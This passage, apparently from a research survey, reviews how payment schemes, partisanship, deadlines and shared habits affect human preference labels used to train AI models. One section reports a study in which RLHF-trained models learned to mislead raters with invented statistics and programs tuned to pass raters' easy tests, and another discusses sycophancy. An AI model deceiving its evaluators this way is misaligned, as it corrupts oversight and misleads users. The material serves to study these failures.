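This depends on how the company records the labels. The table assumes that it records each choice as "longer" or "shorter". If it instead records "left" or "right" and shuffles which response appears on each side, labels on different pairs match 50% of the time for everyone. The honest rater then scores 76 − 50 = 26, but the rater who always chooses the longer response scores 80 − 50 = 30. If every rater always chooses the longer response, their labels match on every pair and each rater scores 100 − 50 = 50, the highest score possible.

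The mathematical guarantees don't cover this case, because they assume that a rater who makes no effort knows nothing about how others will label a particular pair, and anyone can see without effort which response is longer. The company has to know what a shortcut is before it can remove the reward for it.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts peer prediction to comparisons. The method needs only one label from each rater and uses a third response, C. If a rater prefers A to B, that suggests A is good and B is bad, so the rater should expect other people to prefer A to C and C to B. The rater therefore earns a bonus if someone else chooses C over B, and pays a penalty if another person chooses C over A.

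Suppose everyone ranks the three responses the same way and every ranking is equally likely beforehand. If A beats B, then C beats B two-thirds of the time and beats A one-third of the time. With a $1 bonus and a $1 penalty, honest labels earn 33 cents on average, reversed labels lose 33 cents, and random labels earn nothing. If all the raters reversed their labels, however, they would earn as much as if all were honest. Chen and colleagues tested their designs on existing data about sushi preferences and the music site Last.fm, but not with raters who were paid this way.

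Turning a peer-prediction score into a single bonus can also undermine the incentive to label honestly. Zhang and colleagues analyse a method called the peer truth serum, which pays more for a match on a rare label. In the example with long and short responses, a match on "longer" would pay 1/0.8 = 1.25 points and a match on "shorter" would pay 1/0.2 = 5. Honest labelling earns an average of 1.25 points per pair, while always reporting "shorter" earns only 1. But always reporting "shorter" produces a 5-point match on 20% of pairs, compared with 8% for honest labelling. A company that paid only for 5-point matches would therefore encourage raters to report "shorter" every time.

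*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, scoring a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer.

### The cost of a sincere minority view

Peer prediction generally assumes that all raters are imperfectly measuring the same underlying quality. When raters want different things, it can penalize careful raters for their opinions.

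Suppose 80% of raters always prefer one kind of response on political pairs and 20% always prefer the other. The company shuffles the responses and pays for agreement above the 50% expected by chance. A rater in the majority matches a random colleague 80% of the time and scores 30. An equally careful rater in the minority matches 20% of the time and scores −30, while clicking at random would score zero. The minority rater can raise their score to 30 by reporting what they expect the majority to say.

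The company would then lose the information that a fifth of its raters disagreed, and it might mistake the rise in between-rater agreement for greater care. Shaw, Horton and Chen's most successful incentive, which tied pay to predicting other people's answers, carries the same risk. It can improve accuracy when the question has a correct answer, but when raters want different things it rewards them for knowing what the majority will answer.

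A company could instead compare raters only with like-minded colleagues. It would need to know which raters think alike, but age, sex, race and education only weakly predict which responses a rater prefers.

### How many labels a company has to check

A company also has to decide how many labels to check and how the results should affect pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues study these choices with a principal-agent model, a standard tool in economics for situations where an employer can't observe a worker's effort. The company announces a payment rule, and the rater then decides how hard to work by weighing the expected pay against the effort required.

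They compare the company's result with an ideal in which it could see effort directly and pay for exactly the amount it wanted. The difference between the two is the loss from imperfect monitoring. With n checked items, the loss shrinks in proportion to

1/√(n log n) for a pass-or-fail bonus

1/n for linear pay, which rises steadily with the share of checks passed

Going from 100 checks to 10,000 reduces the loss about 14-fold with a pass-or-fail bonus and 100-fold with linear pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of checks. The formulas don't give the size of the loss at a given n, which also depends on how informative each check is and how much raters dislike risk.

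The pass-or-fail bonus improves so slowly because raters can choose any level of effort and have little reason to work much harder than the bonus requires. If each rater were always either very careful or very careless, the company could set the pass mark halfway between the two groups, and its mistakes would fall exponentially as it checked more items.

Suppose a rater earns a bonus for repeating at least 90% of their labels. With 100 repeated pairs, a rater whose true rate is 95% would pass about 99% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, luck matters less, so a rater can be less careful and have the same chance of passing with a true rate of 92%. To prevent this, the company has to move the pass mark closer to the standard it wants, which leaves a rater who meets the standard some chance of failing through bad luck. With n repeated pairs, that chance shrinks only as 1/√(n log n). Raters who dislike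 risk want extra pay to accept it, and this extra pay is the company's loss.

Linear pay has no pass mark to aim for, so one unlucky mismatch costs the rater a little money instead of the whole bonus. Good and bad luck average out as the number of checks grows.

If raters didn't mind risk, the loss would disappear even with a single check, because they would care only about their average pay. The company could make the reward for passing that check large enough to justify the right amount of effort, and lower the basic fee to compensate. If the check were noisy, the basic fee might have to be negative, so a careful but unlucky rater would owe the company money. Few people would accept such a contract for labelling work.

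## Experiments that pay partisans to be accurate

Partisans give higher ratings to chatbot answers that favour their own side, perhaps partly out of loyalty. Survey researchers use the term "expressive responding" for answers people give to support their side, regardless of what they believe.

US unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 survey, more than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) use this case in *You Cannot be Serious* to ask whether supporters of the two parties really believe different things. To find out, they and other political scientists have paid people for correct answers.

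### What payment can show

If Democrats and Republicans give different answers when unpaid but agree when paid to be correct, their beliefs probably never differed as much as their unpaid answers suggested. A difference that remains even when the payment is large is more likely to be sincere.

If payment removes a gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, the gap could have come from expressive responding or satisficing. A Democrat who knows that unemployment is low under a Republican president but says it is high is responding expressively. A Democrat who doesn't know the figure may instead assume it is high because a Republican is in office. This is satisficing, because the assumption saves them the effort of thinking about what they have read. Only satisficing is a form of inattention, since the expressive responder has considered the question and put loyalty ahead of accuracy.

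Random clicking hides differences between the parties, so a drop in random clicking can't explain why payment shrinks the gap. Suppose the two sides would differ by 20 percentage points if everyone read carefully. If 30% of answers are random, the recorded gap is 0.7 × 20 = 14 points. If payment cuts random answers to 10%, the gap grows to 18 points. So when payment narrows a gap, it must be reducing answers based on party loyalty or party-based guessing by enough to outweigh this effect.

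### Questions about the economy

Prior and colleagues ran two surveys with nationally representative US samples, of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Respondents to each survey answered five factual questions on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. In each survey, a randomly chosen group earned money for every correct answer, $1 in 2004 and $2 in 2008. George W. Bush, a Republican, was president at the time, so the researchers generally expected Republicans to understate economic problems and Democrats to overstate them.

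Among unpaid partisans, 39.6% of answers were errors that favored their own party and 28.1% were errors in the other direction, a gap of 11.5 points. Among paid partisans, the figures were 34.8% and 28.7%, a gap of 6.1 points. Payment therefore reduced the gap by 5.4 points, or almost half, though the margin of error on that reduction is about 5 points.

In 2008, another group got no money but read a message in red asking them to answer as accurately as they could. Their gap was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 in the paid group and 9.9 in the group that got neither. The request alone seems to have reduced the gap about as much as paying $2 an answer.

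Payment and the request mainly affected people who knew a lot about politics. Without an incentive to be accurate, they leaned further towards their own party than less knowledgeable partisans did, but this difference disappeared when they had one. Expressive responding explains this well, since people have to know an unwelcome fact before they can withhold it. Satisficing could also explain it if knowledgeable people can work out a better answer when they try.

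Even on politically loaded questions, most errors occurred because people didn't know the answer, and had little to do with party. About 68% of the unpaid partisans' answers were wrong. If errors would otherwise have fallen equally in both directions, partisanship caused at most 11.5 of those 68 points, or about a sixth of the errors. The share depends on how close an estimate had to be to count as correct.

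*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result from a large online survey in 2008 and an MTurk experiment in 2012. According to Prior and colleagues, payment in these studies reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half. The MTurk experiment also paid people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further. So some people who still gave partisan answers when paid for correct ones knew they were guessing.

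### News headlines

*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans that tested whether paying people makes them judge news headlines more accurately. Participants judged whether each of 16 headlines was accurate. Eight were true and eight false, and in each set four appealed more to Democrats and four more to Republicans. People in the paid group earned 50 cents for getting at least 13 right and $1 for at least 15.

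In the first experiment, with 462 people, payment raised the average number of correct answers only from 10.4 to 11.0. It had a larger effect on partisan bias, measured as the number of headlines a person called true that favoured their own side, minus the number that favoured the other side. This bias fell 31%, from 1.91 to 1.31.

Nearly all of the change came from true headlines that favoured the other party. Unpaid participants called 38% of these true, and paid participants 52%. Payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines across the four experiments. Paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline, so part of the improvement may have come from extra effort.

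In the study by Rathje and colleagues, liberals averaged 10.9 correct answers without payment and conservatives averaged 9.3. Payment raised the conservatives' average to 10.1 and, judging from the reported effect sizes, raised the liberals' by about half a question. Paying both groups therefore narrowed the gap from about 1.7 questions to 1.3, or by just over a fifth. Rathje and colleagues report that payment closed about half of the gap, but that figure compares paid conservatives with unpaid liberals.

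The second experiment shows that a payment rule can reduce accuracy. Some participants earned one bonus for correctly judging whether headlines were accurate and another for predicting which headlines people in their own party would like. They got about 10.4 headlines right, compared with 11.0 for people who earned only the accuracy bonus. A labelling company that paid raters for agreeing with like-minded colleagues, to avoid penalising minority views, could likewise make their labels on factual pairs less accurate.

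### Guessing what the payer believes

Participants who are paid for accuracy may report the answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct while still believing something else. Rathje and colleagues made this easy by telling participants that the correct answers came from non-partisan fact-checkers. A conservative who distrusts fact-checkers could still predict their verdict and earn the dollar.

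The fourth experiment tested whether paid participants were only guessing the fact-checkers' verdicts. One group got no money but read a short text about how much people value accuracy and how sharing false stories damages a person's reputation. They called 44% of the other side's true headlines accurate, compared with 49% of the paid group and 35% of people who got neither the money nor the text. The text had about 63% of the effect of the money, which suggests that guessing the verdicts doesn't fully explain why payment changed people's answers. But the text also promised participants feedback on their accuracy, which gave them another reason to match the official answers, and the text did not significantly reduce overall partisan bias.

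Few participants said afterwards that they had answered against their real beliefs to earn money, although people may be reluctant to admit that.

### Claims that people have never seen

Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, argue that earlier experiments used material that exaggerated the effect of payment. Official statistics and well-known headlines have public answers, so people can often recall the truth if they want to. Stein and colleagues instead wrote 20 short messages about politically sensitive findings from academic journals, and reversed the finding in half of them. Few participants would have seen the original research.

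Stein and colleagues ran three studies with 1,344 liberals and conservatives in total. In the first, on MTurk, participants gained 10 cents for each message they classified correctly and lost 10 cents for each mistake. The second, on Prolific, raised both amounts to $1.50. The table compares the results with those of the earlier experiments. In Stein and colleagues' studies, the gap is how much more often people called a message true when it suited their politics than when it didn't, averaged over true and false messages.

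| Experiment | Material | Gap without payment | Gap with payment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | Political facts | – | – | Slightly over 50% |
| Prior and colleagues | Economic facts | 11.5 points | 6.1 points | 47% |
| Rathje and colleagues, first experiment | News headlines | 1.91 headlines | 1.31 headlines | 31% |
| Stein and colleagues, 10 cents | Unfamiliar findings | 27 points | 18 points | 34% |
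| Stein and colleagues, $1.50 | Unfamiliar findings | 31 points | 24 points | 22% |

Rewards fifteen times larger were no more effective, so small rewards probably do not explain the remaining gap. However, the two studies used different platforms, and participants on Prolific may have been less careless to begin with, which would have left fewer careless errors for payment to reduce.

A partisan gap that remains when people are paid to be accurate could still come from guessing. Someone who has no idea whether a message is true may pick the answer that suits their politics. In their third study, Stein and colleagues gave participants a safe option by making the payment for calling a message false zero, whether or not it was false. In one group, calling a true message true earned 50 cents and calling a false one true cost $1.50, so it was worth saying "true" only if the participant was more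 than 75% sure. In another group the amounts were reversed, so it was worth saying "true" if the participant was more than 25% sure.

Payment reduced the gap by 39% for true messages and 44% for false ones in the group that needed to be 75% sure, compared with 27% and 36% in the group that needed to be only 25% sure. If people had been using politics only to break ties, the gap should have almost vanished in the 75% group. Stein and colleagues conclude that many participants were confident in their partisan answers. But some may not have worked out what the payment rule implied, and so would have answered much the same under either rule.

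Stein and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been predicting what social scientists think. If so, partisans' real beliefs differ more than their paid answers do, and even less of the original gap was expressive.

### Three reasons for sharing false news

The payment experiments can't easily distinguish loyalty from low effort. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tried to measure similar causes separately by studying why people share false news. They compared three explanations: people may believe the story (confusion), know it is false and share it anyway (deliberate choice), or not think about whether it is true (inattention).

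They first showed 36 political headlines to about 1,000 MTurk workers. Half judged whether each headline was accurate, and the other half said whether they would consider sharing it. The first group rated true headlines accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but the second group was only 6 points more likely to consider sharing them. When a headline suited their politics, workers were 10 points more likely to rate it accurate and 19 points more likely to consider sharing it. For example, only 16% of Republicans rated a false headline about police arresting more than 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests as accurate, but 51% said they would consider sharing it.

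A later experiment, also on MTurk, estimated how much of the sharing of false headlines was due to each of the three causes. The main analysis covered 398 people who said they sometimes shared political content. A control group said how likely they were to share each of 24 headlines. The other group rated each headline's accuracy before answering the sharing question, so they had to think about accuracy every time.

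Let C be the share of false headlines that the control group would pass on, and T the share in the group that rated accuracy first. Let a be the proportion of the false headlines in T that people had just rated as accurate. Then

inattention = (C − T)/C

confusion = a × T/C

deliberate choice = (1 − a) × T/C

For every 100 false headlines that the control group would share, the other group would share about 49, adjusted for group size. The difference of 51 counts as inattention. People had rated about 68% of the remaining 49 as accurate, so 33 count as confusion and the other 16 as deliberate choice.

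| Cause | Share of false-news sharing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 51.2% | 38.4–62.0% |
| Confusion | 33.1% | 25.1–42.4% |
| Deliberate choice | 15.8% | 11.1–21.5% |

Inattention and confusion each explain significantly more than deliberate choice does, but the difference between inattention and confusion is not statistically significant. Pennycook and colleagues thought of this analysis only after running the experiment, though it gave similar results in both rounds of data collection.

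Ideology may cause more than 16% of the sharing, because it can also affect sharing that this split counts as confusion or inattention. Sincere partisan beliefs count as confusion, and people were more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics. People who don't think about accuracy still decide what to share on some basis, and the first experiment suggests that political appeal mattered more than truth.

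"Inattention" here means something narrower than carelessness. A person may read a headline closely, enjoy it and share it without asking whether it is true. Similarly, a rater may read both responses carefully but pick the more appealing one without checking its claims, and attention checks would not catch this.

The estimate for inattention may also be too high. Someone who has just called a headline false may be embarrassed to say they would share it, even if they would otherwise have shared it knowingly. The formula would count that deliberate sharing as inattention.

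A subtler version of the experiment gave participants less reason to feel embarrassed. They rated the accuracy of one unrelated, non-political headline at the start and then answered only the sharing questions. This also made them more selective about what to share, and the effect was largest for the headlines that seemed least plausible. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022) points out that a reminder about accuracy should make little difference to people who already know a story is false and want to share it anyway.

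### The dispute over accuracy prompts

These prompts have small effects in absolute terms. Pennycook and colleagues report that in two experiments the prompt made the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines 2.0 and 2.4 times as large. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020) reports that a prompt nearly tripled this gap for news about the pandemic. But the gap was small to begin with, and in the two experiments from 2021 it grew by only about 5 or 6 points on a 100-point scale.

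Pennycook and colleagues also sent a prompt to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources they shared rose by 0.007 from 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1. This probably understates the effect on people who saw the message, because many may not have opened it that day.

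Researchers have disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on Republicans. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* (2022) defends the method, and *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) is a joint analysis by both sides of 21 datasets with 27,828 participants. Prompts made Republicans more selective in all 70 versions of the analysis. But the effect of the single-headline prompt differed significantly between the parties, which was a critical test for one side. In the first two prompt experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, the effect was about half as large for Republicans as for Democrats.

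More recent evidence from Chinese readers doesn't settle how much inattention matters. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026) found that people were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had failed to recognise it as false. The paper describes this as consistent with the inattention explanation, but the confusion explanation predicts it more directly, since these people wanted to share what they believed. All participants judged each claim's accuracy before saying whether they would share it, which the paper acknowledges may have made them more attentive to accuracy.

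### What carries over to preference labels

Paying raters for accuracy can test for partisan bias in preference labels when one response is factually correct. Suppose one response says unemployment fell under a president and the other says it rose. A company can check the figure and pay raters who choose correctly. If liberals and conservatives then agree more often, some of their earlier disagreement came from loyalty or party-based shortcuts.

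Many such pairs will involve unfamiliar claims, like the findings in the experiments by Stein and colleagues, rather than familiar facts like the unemployment rate. A rater comparing two detailed answers about the effects of a tax credit may never have seen the claims in either one before. Payment might then leave most of the partisan gap in place. But raters can often look things up, which Prior and colleagues tried to prevent with time limits. A bonus could reduce the gap more among raters who have a search engine and enough time to use it.

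Paying for accuracy doesn't work when the choice depends on values. The two responses about voter identification may both be free of false statements, so there is no neutral correct answer to reward. A bonus would reward raters for guessing the company's view, as golden questions that touch on values do, and it could shrink the partisan gap without changing what anyone prefers.

The exception is a project that asks raters to apply a written rule, such as choosing the more even-handed response. A company can pay raters for applying the rule correctly, whatever they think of it, to test whether they were substituting their own preferences for it. This can't reveal which response raters would prefer themselves, so it can't show whether partisans are sincere when they rate their own side's answers highly.

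### The missing experiment

The partisans in these experiments judged facts and headlines rather than comparing AI responses. A direct test would recruit equal numbers of people who had identified as liberal and conservative before the study, and give them two kinds of response pairs. In factual pairs, one response would contain a factual error about politics, and half of these errors would flatter liberals and half conservatives. In value-laden pairs, both responses would be accurate, but one would lean liberal and the other conservative.

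One group of raters would receive a flat fee. A second would also earn a bonus for answering questions about the content of each response, such as which one mentioned the cost of getting an identity card. This would reward careful reading without favoring either side. A third would earn a bonus for choosing the correct response, but only on factual pairs. The table shows how each cause should affect the gap between liberals and conservatives.

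| Cause | Effect of the reading bonus | Effect of the accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Party-based shortcuts | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks |
| Expressive responding | Little change | Gap shrinks |
| Sincere beliefs or values | Little change | Little change |
| Random clicking that hides a sincere gap | Gap widens | Gap widens |

The reading bonus is the more useful of the two for preference labels because it also works on value-laden pairs. If it made liberals' and conservatives' choices more alike, skimming would explain some of their apparent disagreement over values. If the gap between their choices stayed the same or grew, values would be the better explanation.

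Raters could still earn the accuracy bonus by guessing the company's view. To limit this, the researchers could use facts that raters can check for themselves, such as how a senator voted. They should also show raters some pairs again weeks later, to measure how random each rater's choices are.

The experiment would be affordable. Detecting a fall in the partisan gap from 10 points to 5 would take about 12,500 labels for each kind of pair, split between two payment groups, if all the labels were independent. Just over 300 raters could supply these by judging 40 pairs each. The experiment would actually need more labels, because labels from the same rater tend to be similar. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference at $1 to $10, so 12,500 labels would cost $12,500 to $125,000, plus the bonuses.

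## Time limits, hard tasks and errors that all raters share

A bonus can make a rater try harder, but it doesn't give them more time or knowledge. Suppose two chatbot answers give different safe doses for a medicine, and the wrong answer sounds more certain. A rater with three minutes may run out of time before finding a reliable source. A rater with a free afternoon may find the usual dose but not know whether it applies to someone with kidney disease. A pharmacist may read both answers closely and still trust the wrong one because it sounds like an expert wrote it.

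All three raters would choose the wrong answer without being careless or politically motivated. A longer deadline would help the hurried rater, and a specialist could replace the one who lacks medical knowledge. The pharmacist might choose correctly if both answers sounded equally certain.

### Deadlines and pay

Google's contracted raters were complaining about short deadlines by 2023. A Bloomberg investigation that year, quoted by OSNews, found that raters had as little as three minutes to check an answer. Some answers gave medicine doses or explained state laws, and OnLabor (2023) reports that the raters lacked the background knowledge to tell whether the answers were true.

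The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. About 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said this time was often too short to do the task accurately. A third skipped tasks or passed them on every week for lack of time. The survey spread through social media and workers' networks, so it probably attracted people with complaints. Respondents also included content moderators and search raters, who don't compare chatbot responses.

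Some pay rules lower raters' hourly earnings when they work carefully. A rater for the vendor Telus described having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. At $14 an hour, which other Telus raters reported earning, the task would pay about $1.17, so a rater who spent ten minutes on it would earn the equivalent of $7 an hour. A rater who rushed for this reason and failed an attention check would be counted as careless, although the vendor's pay rule caused the haste.

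*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes conditions at GlobalLogic, which employs about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google. Generalists started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Google said that GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, was responsible for working conditions, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Content moderators had to maintain 97% accuracy. Raters agree on far fewer than 97% of preference pairs, so a similar target for preference labels would push them to guess the expected answer.

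Specialists can earn much more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising up to $400 for lawyers. High rates don't guarantee stable work. The recruitment company Mercor offers $90 an hour on average, according to VnExpress's *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. But one contractor who moved between two Mercor projects reported doing nearly identical tasks for $5 an hour less. Mercor called the claims inaccurate and said it had always described the first project as temporary.

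Vendors also monitor how raters work. In October 2026 the privacy group Noyb filed complaints about how Outlier, Scale AI's labelling platform, tracks its 900,000 workers (Euronews, *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?*, 2026). Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing (Popular AI, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026). A vendor that monitors raters' screens could easily record how long each label takes.

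### What a quick answer can reveal

A quick answer may mean that the rater didn't read the responses or that the choice was easy. The method that Echenique and colleagues use to interpret response times assumes that a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives the formula:

evidence after time t = (rA − rB) × t + random noise

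The rater chooses A when the evidence reaches ½ and B when it reaches −½. The probability of choosing A then exactly matches the Bradley-Terry formula.

A rater in a hurry settles for less evidence. If the threshold is θ/2 and d is the score gap rA − rB, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θd))

average time = θ × tanh(θd/2) / (2d)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The formula for choices is the scaled model of inattention. A company can estimate only the product θd from choices alone, but it can separate θ from d if it also has response times. A's share of the labels minus B's, divided by the average response time, equals 2d/θ, which can be combined with θd to work out both values.

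The table applies these formulas to a careful rater (θ = 1) and a hasty one (θ = 0.5). Times are percentages of the careful rater's average time on an exact tie. The last column shows the score gap a company would infer if it wrongly assumed every rater was careful.

| Rater | True score gap | Picks the better response | Average time | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 62% | 98% | 0.5 |
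| Careful | 3 | 95% | 60% | 3 |
| Hasty | 0.5 | 56% | 25% | 1 |
| Hasty | 3 | 82% | 21% | 6 |

The company would think the hasty rater felt twice as strongly as they did. A careful rater would answer that quickly only on a pair with a gap of about 9.4, and would then almost never pick the worse response. The hasty rater picks the worse response 18% of the time. So the company could tell the two raters apart if it had many labels on pairs of known difficulty, but not if it had only one quick answer.

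Response times are much harder to use when the responses are long, because they include reading time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that adding response times clearly improved predictions of which images people prefer, but people can take in two images at a glance. Two 400-word answers take over three minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and the final decision may take only a few seconds. The recorded time would therefore depend mostly on the length of the answers and how fast the rater reads.

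Response times are most useful for finding labels that are too quick to be genuine. Someone who submits a choice between two 400-word answers after ten seconds can't have read them. A slow response is much weaker evidence of care, because a rater who knows about the timer can just wait.

### Wrong answers and a time limit

Strict deadlines can also make response times uninformative. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check answers that language models gave before and after RLHF. On one of the two tasks, the raters used all the time allowed in both cases but made many more mistakes on the answers given after RLHF.

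That task was to answer questions about long passages. The model chose one of two answers and generated an argument for it, and the rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take around 15 minutes to read. The other task was programming. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

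The 35 people who judged the passages came from Upwork, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Both groups had a financial reason to try hard. A correct judgement about a passage paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. A judgement about a program paid $9 if the rater was certain and right, and $1 if certain and wrong.

Wen and colleagues trained two models on the passages, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other imitated public votes on Arena. The table gives the share of all judgements that were wrong and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct.

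| Model | Judgements wrong, before | After | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, trained on untimed judgements | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, trained on Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' own accuracy, but raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers.

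Random clicking between two answers would be wrong only half the time, so it can't explain an error rate of 58.5%. Raters didn't become lazier either. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and tested them slightly more. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the model, so a few gullible people didn't cause the change.

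The trained models were better at making wrong answers convincing. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which was easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. On a question about free access to research journals, one model's argument included made-up figures for the benefits to the British and Australian economies. A rater chose the wrong answer and cited those figures as the reason.

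The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on testing. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote, and the untrained model's failed the first one.

The programming experiment may exaggerate how easily such deception arises. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward may have directed the model towards programs that pass easy tests and little else. The Arena model had no such reward and still misled people more often.

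### Raters who agree on the wrong answer

Wen and colleagues also found that, on the programming task, one rater's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with another's, but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If raters made their mistakes independently, their verdicts would be correlated only through the program's correctness, at about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The much higher figure means that they tended to approve the same bad programs and reject the same good ones, which helps explain why these errors are hard to detect.

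Raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was actually correct. The raters probably checked programs in much the same way, by running a few simple inputs and approving the program if it worked. A company that measured quality by agreement between raters would find these raters fairly reliable.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may push raters' judgements in the same direction, so that checks based on agreement don't remove the error. For example, if everyone has five minutes to compare two essays, they may all choose the one with the better opening, and their labels would match even though nobody had read both essays in full.

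Rater values don't explain the programming errors either. A program that crashes on large numbers doesn't appeal more to supporters of one political party than another, and the students can't have wanted to approve it, because they lost money when they did.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Most preference labels can't be checked by running a set of tests, so it is harder to tell a shared taste from an error. People often prefer longer answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence of this in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and in large public votes. In those votes, controlling for length substantially changes the ranking of models. Some longer answers are better because they contain more. The same paper describes two attempts to make reward models ignore length. Both lowered overall accuracy at predicting people's choices and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where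 people favoured the longer response.

Whether a preference for longer answers is an error depends on the standard. If nearly all users would choose the longer answer after reading both, a label favoring it correctly records what they want. The same label is an error if the developer told raters to choose the more accurate response and the extra length is padding. Differences in values between raters can't explain a preference that nearly all of them share.

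*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a public voting site run by the French government, makes a similar distinction. It warns that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully and rely on length, tone or formatting. But it attributes many of the known biases, such as a tendency to give too much weight to the opening of a response, to ordinary human judgement, which a site can't easily correct while collecting votes.

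Vague instructions can encourage these habits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how people respond to structure, jargon, length and flattery, and asked raters on Prolific to pay close attention to both the content and the formatting of responses. The instructions didn't rank the two, so a rater who chose a tidy list over a slightly more accurate paragraph could reasonably claim to have followed them.

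Confident wording is easier to classify as a source of error, because it can make people miss false statements. In 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that raters overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers. The invented economic statistics probably worked the same way. Few people would say they want confident falsehoods, so labels that favour them are wrong by the rater's own considered judgement as well as by any factual check.

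### Flattery

Raters' preference for flattery looks like a political bias in some datasets and not in others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy bias as a tendency to reward answers that agree with the view in the user's request over answers that are true, so the political direction of the bias changes with the request. Suppose half of the users who ask about requiring voter identification support it and half oppose it, and raters choose the response that agrees with the user 60% of the time. Responses in favour of the requirement would win half of all comparisons. A company checking for a political lean would find none, even though raters favoured responses that agreed with the user.

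In Anthropic's early data and on Arena, however, the person who wrote the request usually also chose the winner. If a conservative asks a question that implies a conservative view and then picks the conservative answer, we can't tell whether they enjoyed the agreement or thought the answer was right. A company could separate these explanations by showing the same responses to other raters with varied politics. Raters drawn to flattery would favour whichever answer suited the user, while raters acting on their own politics would favour the same side regardless of who asked.

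Newer evidence suggests that flattery influences labels less than its reputation implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) scored responses in Anthropic's data, Arena votes and the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues for how much they validated the user, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The biggest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

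That weakens the claim that raters generally reward flattery. They could still be seriously biased on particular subjects, such as personal advice, where the same paper cites evidence that people prefer and trust flattering answers. Even a small average bias in the labels can matter, because training can enlarge it, as it does with length.

### Effort, time and skill

More effort reduces these errors only if the rater could find the mistake by looking for it. Suppose one response in each pair contains a false claim but sounds more confident. A rater checks the claim in 70% of pairs and, given their knowledge and the time limit, finds the mistake in 30% of those checks, so they catch 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the mistakes. When they miss the mistake, they choose the false response 80% of the time.

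The numbers in the table are invented, but they show how much each change could achieve.

| Change | Mistakes caught | Chooses the false response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 63% |
| The rater checks every pair | 30% | 56% |
| More time or skill doubles the chance of finding a mistake | 42% | 46% |
| Both of these | 60% | 32% |
| Both responses sound equally confident | 21% | 40% |

Even if raters made a perfect effort, most would still vote for the false response, so a larger panel wouldn't help. Matching the tone of the responses brings the error rate below 50%, even though raters catch no more mistakes. If the rater had an 80% chance of finding a mistake to begin with, perfect effort would cut the error rate from 35% to 16%, and inattention would be the main problem.

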